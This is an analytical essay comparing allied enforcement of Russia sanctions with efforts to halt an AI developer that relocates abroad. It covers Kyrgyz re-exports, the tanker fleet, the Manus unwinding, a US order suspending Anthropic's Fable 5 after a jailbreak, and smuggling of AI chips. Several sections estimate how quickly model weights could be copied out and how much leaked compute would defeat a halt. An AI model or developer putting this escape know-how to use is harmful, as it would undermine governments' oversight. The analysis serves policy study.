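The EU had long opposed secondary sanctions on principle, but in June 2023 it gave itself the power to ban exports of particular goods to an entire country. The European Commission's *Making sanctions effective* calls this a last resort, for use only after the country's authorities have had a chance to respond. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, had visited Kyrgyzstan by June 2023. Until 2026, he and other officials kept asking the Kyrgyz government to stop re-exports.

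The ban took effect on 24 April 2026. Since February, vetoes by Hungary and Slovakia had held up the package that contained it, according to Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package*. The ban covers machining centres, which cut metal parts precisely enough for weapons, and communications equipment such as routers, which can also relay data from drones.

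To justify the ban, the EU compared the first ten months of 2025 with the period before the war. Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority items from the EU were almost 800 per cent higher, and its exports of them to Russia were 1,200 per cent higher. These percentages are so large because Kyrgyzstan had traded very little in such goods before the war. The EU's choice of routers fits the Kyiv School of Economics' finding that network equipment was the main high-priority product still going through the customs union.

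One quick result came in late May, when the Kyrgyz justice ministry suspended 50 companies that it said were involved in risky transactions, according to the research firm Kharon. On 9 June the EU held a day of training in Bishkek, the capital, for Kyrgyz banks, exporters and logistics companies (Bland, 2026, *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny*). But in July the EU sanctioned three more Kyrgyz companies and a bank. In November the Commission proposed a ban on dealings with the country's crypto providers, according to BlackSeaNews.

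It is too early to know whether fewer machines and routers reach Russia this way, and Kyrgyz statistics may never show it. China recorded nearly $22 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan in 2025, while the Kyrgyz statistics office recorded only $4.8 billion of imports from China. Dealers can also avoid the ban by ordering the same router through Kazakhstan, which is in the same customs union. Kazakhstan's imports from the EU have risen by nearly 70 per cent.

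Daniyar Amangeldiev, Kyrgyzstan's first deputy prime minister, complained in February that the EU's approach resembled "beat the small so the big are afraid", as quoted in mts.kg's *The volumes of imported machinery and radio equipment in Kyrgyzstan*. He had a point, because Russia gets up to 90 per cent of its sanctioned technology from China, according to a Bloomberg estimate that Goedemans cites for the Atlantic Council. Experts at a briefing described in UK Defence Journal's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan but China question remains unanswered* said the harder question was whether the EU could ever apply the same measure to China. Europe loses almost nothing by refusing to sell two types of machine to a country of 7.4 million people, but China could retaliate strongly enough to hurt every member state.

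### Why third countries help only a little

Companies in Kyrgyzstan or the United Arab Emirates have no general duty to obey European sanctions. The United Nations Security Council could create one, but Russia has a veto there. European Interest's *Examining sanctions* reports that the Kyrgyz government insists its companies comply with domestic law and international obligations. That may well be true even of companies that resell European machines to Russia.

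The Eurasian Economic Union's open borders make re-export easy in Central Asia. Kyrgyzstan does not border Russia, so goods bound for Russia usually leave through Kazakhstan. To stop the trade reliably, Kyrgyzstan would have to restore customs checks on its border with Kazakhstan, which would undermine the open-border arrangement that also gives Kyrgyz farmers and manufacturers access to the Russian market.

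Kyrgyzstan would also lose money by stopping the trade. Its economy has grown by about 9 per cent a year, and analysts attribute much of that growth to goods on their way to Russia, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU sanctions envoy arrives in Bishkek to warn Kyrgyzstan*. The EU had little to offer because the mandate of its sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, did not allow him to promise financial incentives. He could mostly warn governments about what would happen if they refused.

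Sanctions give large countries a further reason to stay out, because Russia has to offer better terms to its remaining buyers when the coalition's buyers leave. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a sanctions dispute with three players: the coalition, Russia, and a large bystander that represents India and China together. The coalition is willing to accept some losses to hurt Russia, while the bystander sets whatever trade policy serves it best. India did much the same with oil, raising its purchases of Russian crude well above their earlier level and getting a discount.

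Third countries cooperate when a threat is specific and complying requires little of them. A bank can turn down Russian customers to keep its dollar account, and a government can close 50 small companies. Neither step requires the country to give up all its trade with Russia.

### Uneven enforcement inside the EU

The EU sets common sanctions rules, but 27 customs services enforce them. *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, covers February 2022 to the end of 2025. It found that the sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most, but that differences between countries let exporters go "forum-shopping", sending goods out through whichever country checks least.

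Baltic customs officers ask for more documents than officers elsewhere before they let sensitive goods leave, while Italy and Bulgaria ask for fewer, according to The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026). A Dutch exporter can therefore avoid stricter checks in Riga by shipping through Bulgaria. The Commission's detailed guidance is not binding, and the legal texts are ambiguous in places, so officers acting in good faith could reach different decisions about the same shipment.

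Even the Baltic states were not always strict. In a single month of 2022, a Latvian freight company working with a Kazakh shell firm sent more than 250 shipments, 71 of which contained goods that the EU had already banned for Russia. The customs papers did not show that the electronics entered Kazakhstan. The EU later banned exporters from sending many sensitive goods through Russia to other countries. An April 2026 regulation added more goods to that ban, but it also lets the authorities approve Hungarian shipments of one type of lubricant to Azerbaijan.

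Tips from the public have not made up for weak checks. The Commission received 2,600 whistleblower reports, some of them surely useless, and passed on only 10 per cent to national authorities or the EU's diplomats. Member states don't have to tell the Commission what they did with those, so it has no good way of knowing how many led to a fine or a prosecution. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, called enforcement "seriously underpowered" in *EU technology-trade sanctions on Russia* (2025).

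Customs officers cannot stop goods that never enter Europe. The auditors describe "false backfilling", in which a European company's subsidiary in a third country makes the banned product and sells it to Russia. They cite a Kyiv School of Economics estimate that subsidiaries of Western companies produced 44 per cent of the goods that non-sanctioning countries exported to Russia. The estimate probably refers to goods with military uses, because Russia buys so many Chinese cars and phones that 44 per cent would be implausibly high for all trade.

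### The oil price cap and the tanker fleet

The coalition had a similar experience with oil. It wanted to cut Russia's income without taking Russian oil off the world market. From December 2022, it let its companies ship and insure the oil for other countries only if the oil sold within a price cap, initially $60 a barrel for crude. The coalition could use these companies as a control point because they handled much of the world's tanker trade. Russia got around them with a "shadow fleet" of tankers that didn't use coalition services. Many of these ships are so old that the EU now lets European companies help scrap them.

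The EU has been adding to its restrictions ever since. In April 2026 it listed 46 more tankers, according to Euromaidan Press' *EU’s 20th sanctions package hits 20 Russian banks, 46 shadow fleet tankers* (2026). It also targeted an Indonesian oil terminal and required European owners selling a tanker to include a contract clause barring its transfer to Russia. In July it extended its listing rules to ships that refuel and tow the shadow fleet. The price cap has also been difficult to manage. The EU tied it to market prices in 2025, but after severe disruption in the oil market it suspended further adjustments until July 2027, apparently so that expensive oil would not raise the cap. The April regulation also prepares a full ban on European shipping services for Russian oil, which would be simpler to enforce than a price limit. The Council must consider the G7's discussions before deciding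 whether to apply the ban.

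## Whether allies could stop a relocating AI project as fast

The coalition spent years trying to close the leaks, but it took its first measures within days, and those days are what make 2022 look encouraging for a halt on AI. The argument from one case to the other has five premises:

1. In 2022 the allies went from the trigger to a joint decision in three days.
2. Russia could not move its assets in that time.
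3. The allies commanded the control points.
4. They agreed on what had happened.
5. A relocating AI project, meaning a developer that moves its weights, chips, staff or money abroad to escape a halt order, is like Russia in these respects.

If all five were true, allies could probably stop such a project in less than a week. The first is true of the reserves freeze and the SWIFT decision, but these were the coalition's fastest decisions, and the oil embargo took 99 days. The second is roughly true, partly because markets were shut for the weekend. The third holds much better for the reserves than for goods. Nobody in the coalition disputed that Russian tanks had crossed the border. Most of the doubt is about the fifth.

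### What the project would have to move

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and the small size of this file is a large part of the problem. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second would move it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A model ten times larger would take just over two hours. Between the invasion of Ukraine and the allies' joint statement, the same link could have carried nearly 300 copies of the one-terabyte file.

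A company can defend against thieves by limiting how fast data leaves its servers, but this doesn't help if its own managers have decided to move the project abroad.

Weights also differ from reserves in that a copy works as well as the original. Russia's bonds were entries in Euroclear's books, and a copy of the entry would have been useless. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing looks missing.

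Everything else moves more slowly. The table compares rough moving times with the four intervals of the reserves freeze and shows whether a project that began moving at the start of each interval could finish before it ended. The first time is a calculation, and the others are estimates.

| What moves | Time needed | Warning to plan (3 to 4 months) | Trigger to agreement (under 3 days) | Agreement to legal force (2 to 6 days) | Legal force to practical effect (hours at most) |
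|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Staff | Weeks to months | Yes | No | No | No |
| Money, including new banks and investors | Weeks to months | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chips in large numbers | Months to years | Perhaps | No | No | No |

A company that spends billions of dollars a year needs a bank that will keep handling its payments and investors who will keep funding it, even though a few researchers could fly out in a day and a single bank transfer can clear almost as fast.

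How fast allies would need to act depends on what the project wants to do abroad. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it afterwards takes only a few in a single cluster. A project that only wants to keep running a finished system could send the file abroad and rent chips there, perhaps within a day. The coalition's pace in 2022 would be far too slow to prevent that. A project that wants to train something more powerful has to find a very large data centre, so allies could probably stop it even if they took a month.

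Even if allies stopped an AI project in time, they might not know it. Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to other states that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, even if it has. Euroclear, by contrast, could report the balance of the Russian reserves it held.

For model weights, the useful interval is therefore the first one, from warning to plan. A government that wants to keep weights in the country needs a rule restricting their transfer abroad, and a way to enforce it inside the company, before a crisis creates wide support for such a rule.

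### Why a leading American company could hardly leave

A company that has sent its weights abroad may still be unable to leave the US if it can't move anything else. Woodruff makes the fullest case for this in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay published by the AI safety group Redwood Research. To escape Washington's control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it kept renting computing power from an American cloud company, the government could still act against it by giving orders to the cloud company.

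The president could block most of a move abroad with existing powers, without a vote in Congress. Shipping chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell them, so the Commerce Department can require a licence and refuse to grant it. The move would almost certainly involve some transaction with a foreigner, such as a landlord or a bank, which would let the president use IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law. Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the government could also threaten any that supplied the company abroad. Every major international bank wants to do business in the United States, so sanctions would make it hard for the company even to pay salaries.

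The company also could not leave unnoticed, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff and move millions of chips. The cloud providers, banks and shippers it needed would break the law by helping. Woodruff compares the likely uproar to the one that would follow if Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, announced a move to Canada.

This case is weakest on model weights. Woodruff lists them among the things the president could block under IEEPA, but the law's exemption for informational materials may well cover them, so export controls are a safer legal basis.

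In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reached a similar conclusion about a move to Europe. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses, and some Europeans suggested inviting the company over. Leicht thought they had mistaken it for an ordinary software firm whose engineers might prefer to work in Paris. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at one project in the United States, while all the public supercomputers in the EU's EuroHPC programme together had roughly 57,000 comparable processors. The chips differ in power, so the ratio of about 18 to 1 is approximate, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

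Anthropic's other tie to its home country was capital. It was preparing to list its shares and hoped to do so before its rival OpenAI. If it moved, it would have to start again with nervous investors and a smaller stock exchange.

Both arguments depend partly on what a company would lose by leaving. Woodruff expects a company that abandoned its American assets to fall behind its rivals unless it was already very far ahead, and Leicht doubts that Anthropic would accept even a temporary setback. But if a halt order barred a company from training in the United States, it would lose its position by staying too, so a much smaller operation abroad might look better than none. A few dozen of its researchers may be more tempted to leave than the company itself, since they have no share listing to protect, but they would still need chips. Barnett adds that so few people can advance the most capable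 systems that a government would struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing.

Woodruff expects Washington to stop moves to friendly countries as well, by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services, which would offend the ally less than broad sanctions. There are precedents. The United States pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, and it used secondary sanctions to make Europeans comply with its measures against Iran. If this is right, an American halt order would depend on allied agreement much less than the reserves freeze did. In 2022 the Europeans held most of the reserves, whereas most of the chips that leading developers use are probably in the United States.

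### Chips and developers already abroad

The United States has less power over a company's chips once they are in another country. Suppose an American developer has a large cluster in Singapore. A ban on exporting chips would come too late for those already installed. The US government could threaten the developer and its suppliers, but only Singapore could send officials into the building to switch the machines off.

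In April 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told a member of parliament that the country enforces only its own laws, although it doesn't condone companies that use Singapore to get round other countries' laws (*Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). In August, the Ministry of Trade and Industry added that a foreign state would breach Singapore's sovereignty if it enforced its laws there without consent (*Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach*, 2026). It also offered to help foreign investigations where Singapore's own law allows.

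By November Singapore sounded more cooperative. New American rules required companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for licences for advanced chips (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, 2026). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then said that Singapore was ready to facilitate American checks on how local data centres use such chips (Shah, *US chip restrictions*, 2026). Three days later, on a visit to Beijing, he warned against abusing Singapore's trusted position to bypass American export controls (Yew, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*, 2026). Kazakh and Turkish banks had also become more careful about Russian customers once they faced a specific threat. But shutting down a company that has broken no local law is a considerably bigger step than letting inspectors in,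 and Singapore took months to get this far.

When a developer is based outside the United States, another government has to give the first order. If the developer were French, France would issue the halt order and the United States would be one of the allies asked to help. The United States could refuse to license new chips and discourage banks from dealing with the developer, but a developer with a full data centre can keep training for a long time without new chips or banks. The coalition could do little to a Chinese developer except restrict its chip supply. If the developer had already published its weights, as several Chinese companies do, the project wouldn't need to relocate, since anyone abroad with enough chips could run the model.

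Leicht proposes that American developers move a sizeable minority of their computing and business to allied democracies over time, as a hedge against an American government that behaves badly. A host country could then hold a company to its contracts by threatening to switch off its data centre. More governments would be able to shut down part of a project, but more would also have to agree before it stopped completely. At present, one or two orders from Washington might be enough to stop an American company's project.

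### China's attempt to bring back Manus

China's government has already tried to stop an AI company from moving beyond its control. The startup Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding or market research. Its founders launched the product from China in March 2025. That July the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, which freed it from American limits on investing in Chinese AI and from Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). KrASIA, a business news site, reported that dozens of employees lost their jobs in the move. In December the American company Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion.

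| Date | Step | Months since the move |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manus closes its Chinese offices and moves to Singapore | 0 |
| December 2025 | Meta buys Manus | 5 |
| January 2026 | China's commerce ministry opens an investigation | 6 |
| March 2026 | The authorities bar two founders from leaving China | 8 |
| 27 April 2026 | China's planning agency orders the parties to undo the sale | 9 |
| Early June 2026 | Meta cuts Manus off from its internal data | 11 |
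| 1 September 2026 | Manus operates independently again | 14 |

O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes the planning agency's one-sentence order as China's first use of its foreign investment rules to undo a completed deal. The order called Manus a "project" and named no legal entity, which the firm reads as a sign that Beijing was disregarding the Singapore registration and focusing on the Chinese business behind it.

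China exerted control through the founders. Regulators summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing in March. Both went and then could not leave. Meanwhile, their former employees kept working at Meta's office in Singapore, according to Quartz (2026). If the founders had stayed in Singapore too, Beijing would have had much less to bargain with, though Meta might have given in anyway.

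The order eventually worked. *新加坡谈Manus* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta had walled Manus off since early June. In August Manus announced the separation and said it would delete some users' data dating from after 29 December to satisfy regulators (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). Tencent and other earlier shareholders paid Meta $2 billion to buy the company back, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

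But China undid the sale but did not reverse the company's move. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, reported in October that the overseas headquarters was still in Singapore. Chinese investors now dominated the ownership, however, and all 17 jobs the company was advertising were in Beijing. The authorities had also lifted the founders' travel bans.

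Manus is an imperfect test because it runs on other companies' models and had no large model of its own to move. That made it easier to stop in one way, since China did not have to track down copies of a model file. Beijing still took four months from the sale to issue its order, and Manus needed another four to become independent. Meta had the staff and the technology for about five months before it walled them off, and no order can undo what its engineers learned. A project racing to train a dangerous system could do a great deal in that time. But Beijing was dealing with a takeover and may have seen no reason to hurry.

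Singapore's reaction is the most encouraging part for anyone who wants to stop a relocating project, because the city did not defend the well-known company it had gained. According to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, said that China's intervention had broken no local law and that the home government decides whether a technology company may leave for Singapore. But China matters far more to Singapore than one startup does, and a smaller country asking for the same treatment might not get it.

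### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can act when a company is based in its own country and complies. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers.

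Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what happened next. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Then came the formal order:

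| Washington time, 12 June | Step | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 5.21pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter | 0 |
| 8.50pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9.26pm | Amazon's cloud service posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| By 10pm | Both models are offline | Under 5 hours |

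The time of the letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The times of the two notices, converted from universal time, come from copies on IsDown, a site that tracks service failures: *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The letter was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using the models without a licence wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States. American rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic cut off all users worldwide, which the letter did not demand, because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

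About a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, which took effect a few hours later. That is faster than anything the coalition did in 2022. In that time, though, someone at the company could have sent about 15 copies of a one-terabyte file abroad.

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the US export controls on its models but complied the same evening. As far as is known, nobody moved the weights, which is why the company could bring the models back so easily. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. General access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls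 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic had strong reasons to obey. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points to the company's federal contracts and its plan to go public, when investors valued it at $965 billion. A company with less to lose might have gone to court. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written the export laws for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's designation, so its compliance in June wasn't certain.

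The episode is good evidence that one state can quickly stop the use of a model by giving orders to a cooperative domestic company. It doesn't test allied coordination, because the United States acted alone.

### Whether allies would agree on what had happened

The June order offers a hint about the fourth premise. Some allies doubted American intelligence about Russia's troops and plans before the 2022 invasion, which everyone could then watch on television. The evidence for an AI emergency would probably be more like that intelligence than like footage of the invasion. It might be a test result, or a rival company's report about what a model can do.

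In June, the people closest to the evidence disagreed about what it meant. Officials thought Amazon's findings proved a security threat. One told Politico that the government had turned to the controls only after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, and that other models could find those flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic later found in tests that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that no real risk justified them.

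A foreign cabinet asked to join in over a weekend would have had to take sides in this argument, perhaps without seeing the report. Britain was better placed than most because its officials, like American officials, had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Such joint reviews could give allies some shared evidence. But these reviews had not stopped the release, so a British minister who trusted them would have had a reason to doubt the American alarm.

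Allied politicians mostly reacted as customers who had lost a service. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying that it is "never a good idea to have one option". Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, on the danger of becoming "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Before the order, the EU had already proposed measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and the order gave it another argument for them.

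Five days after the order, President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were in the same room at the G7 leaders' meeting in France. In 2022 the allies took less than five days to agree to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves. Amodei urged the group to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation, but Washington doesn't seem to have asked its allies to match its order, and they had no obvious reason to do so.

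The order may also have made allied countries more willing to take in a project that Washington wants to stop. Belgium had little to gain from releasing Russia's reserves, but a leading AI developer would bring its host tax revenue, jobs and a say over a technology that it currently imports. Leicht suggests that allies could attract more of the industry with government contracts, pension fund money, lighter copyright rules and low corporate taxes. He wants them to do so openly and with American consent, but a government could offer the same incentives to a developer fleeing a halt order. The main weakness of such an offer would be the shortage of chips that Leicht identified before June.

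The comparison with 2022 holds reasonably well for a project's chips but poorly for its weights. The allies would probably start by arguing about intelligence, as they were in January 2022. Washington's quick reversal won't have helped, since an ally that had shut down a data centre in solidarity on 13 June would have looked foolish by July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts global safety and governance.

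Allies could avoid some of the argument by promising one another in advance not to host a developer that is under a halt order at home, at least for a few weeks while they examined the evidence. It is hard to agree on whether a model is dangerous, but fairly easy to establish that a developer is under such an order and has moved abroad. Chee came close to this rule when he said that the home government decides whether a company may leave. But every government would be promising to honour orders that it might think mistaken, including orders like the one in June.

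## How much leakage an AI halt could tolerate

Even if allies acted in time, some of what they banned would get through. By 2023, Russia was getting back between a fifth and a half of its lost trade in industrial and dual-use goods through third countries. The bans still did damage, because sanctions aim to raise the target's costs. A factory that gets half its bearings makes fewer vehicles, and blocking each additional bearing does a little more harm.

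A halt is meant to prevent something entirely, such as the training of a system that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. A leakage ratio of 10 per cent would be a very good result for a sanction but could be a complete failure for a halt, because one project could finish that system on smuggled chips even if nine others were stopped. This makes 2022 a weaker guide, even if allies could act against an AI project as fast as they froze Russia's reserves, though how much weaker depends on what leaks.

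### One surviving copy of the weights

Deleting nine of the ten copies of a model solves almost none of a government's problem, because anyone with the tenth copy can make more. This makes a model different from stolen money, where recovering 90 per cent solves most of a bank's problem.

Barnett points out that developers routinely make many copies of a model's weights during training, because they keep the weights on many chips at once and save snapshots. A developer could also extract weights from its own secured machines much more easily than an outside thief could, and might do so before any government started watching. A government that halts a project after training therefore has to assume that a copy survives somewhere.

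Running the copy requires chips, but far fewer than training the model did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a one-terabyte model with some room to spare. Sixteen H100s is also the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. They want governments to adopt their treaty before anyone has trained a dangerous model, so the limit isn't designed to stop people from running one. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor very small clusters too, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

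The harm that one copy of a model could do depends on the model's abilities. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen might do its damage in a single conversation. A model that can replace AI researchers would probably need thousands of copies working at once, on thousands of chips, to make fast progress, so a chip shortage would still slow it down. But its owner could discover better training methods just by running it, without a large training run that inspectors might notice.

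The United States has removed one of its legal tools for controlling weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for the weights of certain AI models, as part of a wider rule on AI exports that the government never enforced. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the Commerce Department formally abolished the category in November 2026. A president who wanted to keep weights in the country would now need a new rule or a letter to the company, like the one Anthropic received in June.

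### Training on the chips that leak

A halt can tolerate more leakage of chips, though it takes very few to break the letter of the proposed treaty. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetical operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they manage half that speed. The time that 1,000 of them need to reach the treaty's ceiling is then:

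10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1,000 × 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost about $31 million.

But crossing the ceiling does not by itself produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better methods let developers do more each year with the same computation. So it is more useful to ask how long a project relying on leaked chips would need to match a leading one.

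Suppose a developer planned to train a model on 100,000 H100s for three months, using about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A halt order stops the training, and the developer moves abroad, where it can get only a fraction of those chips through middlemen. The table uses fractions of 5 and 10 per cent, based on the leakage through Russia's Eurasian neighbours in 2022, and 20 and 50 per cent, which better evidence suggests for all routes.

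| Share that leaks | Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Months to match the planned run | Months if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4.6 days | 59 | 29 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2.3 days | 30 | 22 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 28 hours | 15 | 14 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 11 hours | 6 | 6 |

The last column uses the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, at which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. It also assumes that the project delays training whenever waiting for better methods would let it finish sooner. With 10,000 chips, the project would finish soonest by waiting 11 months and then training for 11.

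Some of the calculation's assumptions favor the project. It applies a trade ratio to a stock of chips, and it gives all the leaked chips to one developer, which would have to put them in one place with enough power and fast connections. It also assumes that no government finds the site. But it leaves out chips from makers outside the coalition, which the project could also use.

With leakage at 5 or 10 per cent, the halt would delay this project by roughly two to five years. Better enforcement adds little delay if methods keep improving. Cutting leakage from 10 to 5 per cent adds 29 months to the delay in the fourth column but only seven in the last. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as sixtyfold a year. At that rate the project would finish in about 10 months with 10,000 chips and 12 with 5,000, so the extra enforcement would add two months.

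This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods as well as chips. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think limiting only one of the two would let progress continue through the other. A research ban can leak too. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but this would fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

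A two-year delay is also more likely to end a project in a narrow halt than in a general one. If only one developer is ordered to stop, its rivals will have overtaken it long before it finishes, and investors will probably give up on it. If the others have all stopped too, the delayed project is the only one still under way, so its backers have a good reason to keep paying.

Governments would at least have time to find a hidden project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, reports that satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. The 10 per cent project is about that size, while the 5 per cent project might pass for an ordinary building. The smaller project would still have to hide its staff, electricity use and purchases for more than two years. Koopmanschap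 and Barten expect that as dangerous training comes to need less computation, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

### Chips smuggled to China

US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, provide direct evidence of how much such controls leak. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

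Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) quotes an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. That figure counts physical chips, many of them newer and faster than the H100, so the two numbers are compatible.

Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It added up the alleged cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. This gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the probable number of dealers in China by what each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The similarity of the results is reassuring, but both depend on guesses. The detection rate, for instance, is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

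Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If those chips never reached China, the alleged total would fall by about two-fifths. Epoch AI allowed for that possibility in its model.

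Trade statistics provide a separate check, as they did for Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling.

Some of the methods resemble those of the shell companies in Kazakhstan. Grunewald finds that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need. One firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have required more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

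Even American officials do not seem to know the true number. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that Huang "could not, or would not" say how many chips had been diverted. McGuire also points out that American rules still do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so suppliers can sell to the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker without a licence.

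Nobody can calculate a leakage ratio for AI chips, because nobody knows how many China would have bought without the controls. Leakage was about 13 per cent if the controls stopped China from buying the equivalent of 5 million H100s, and a third if they stopped only 2 million.

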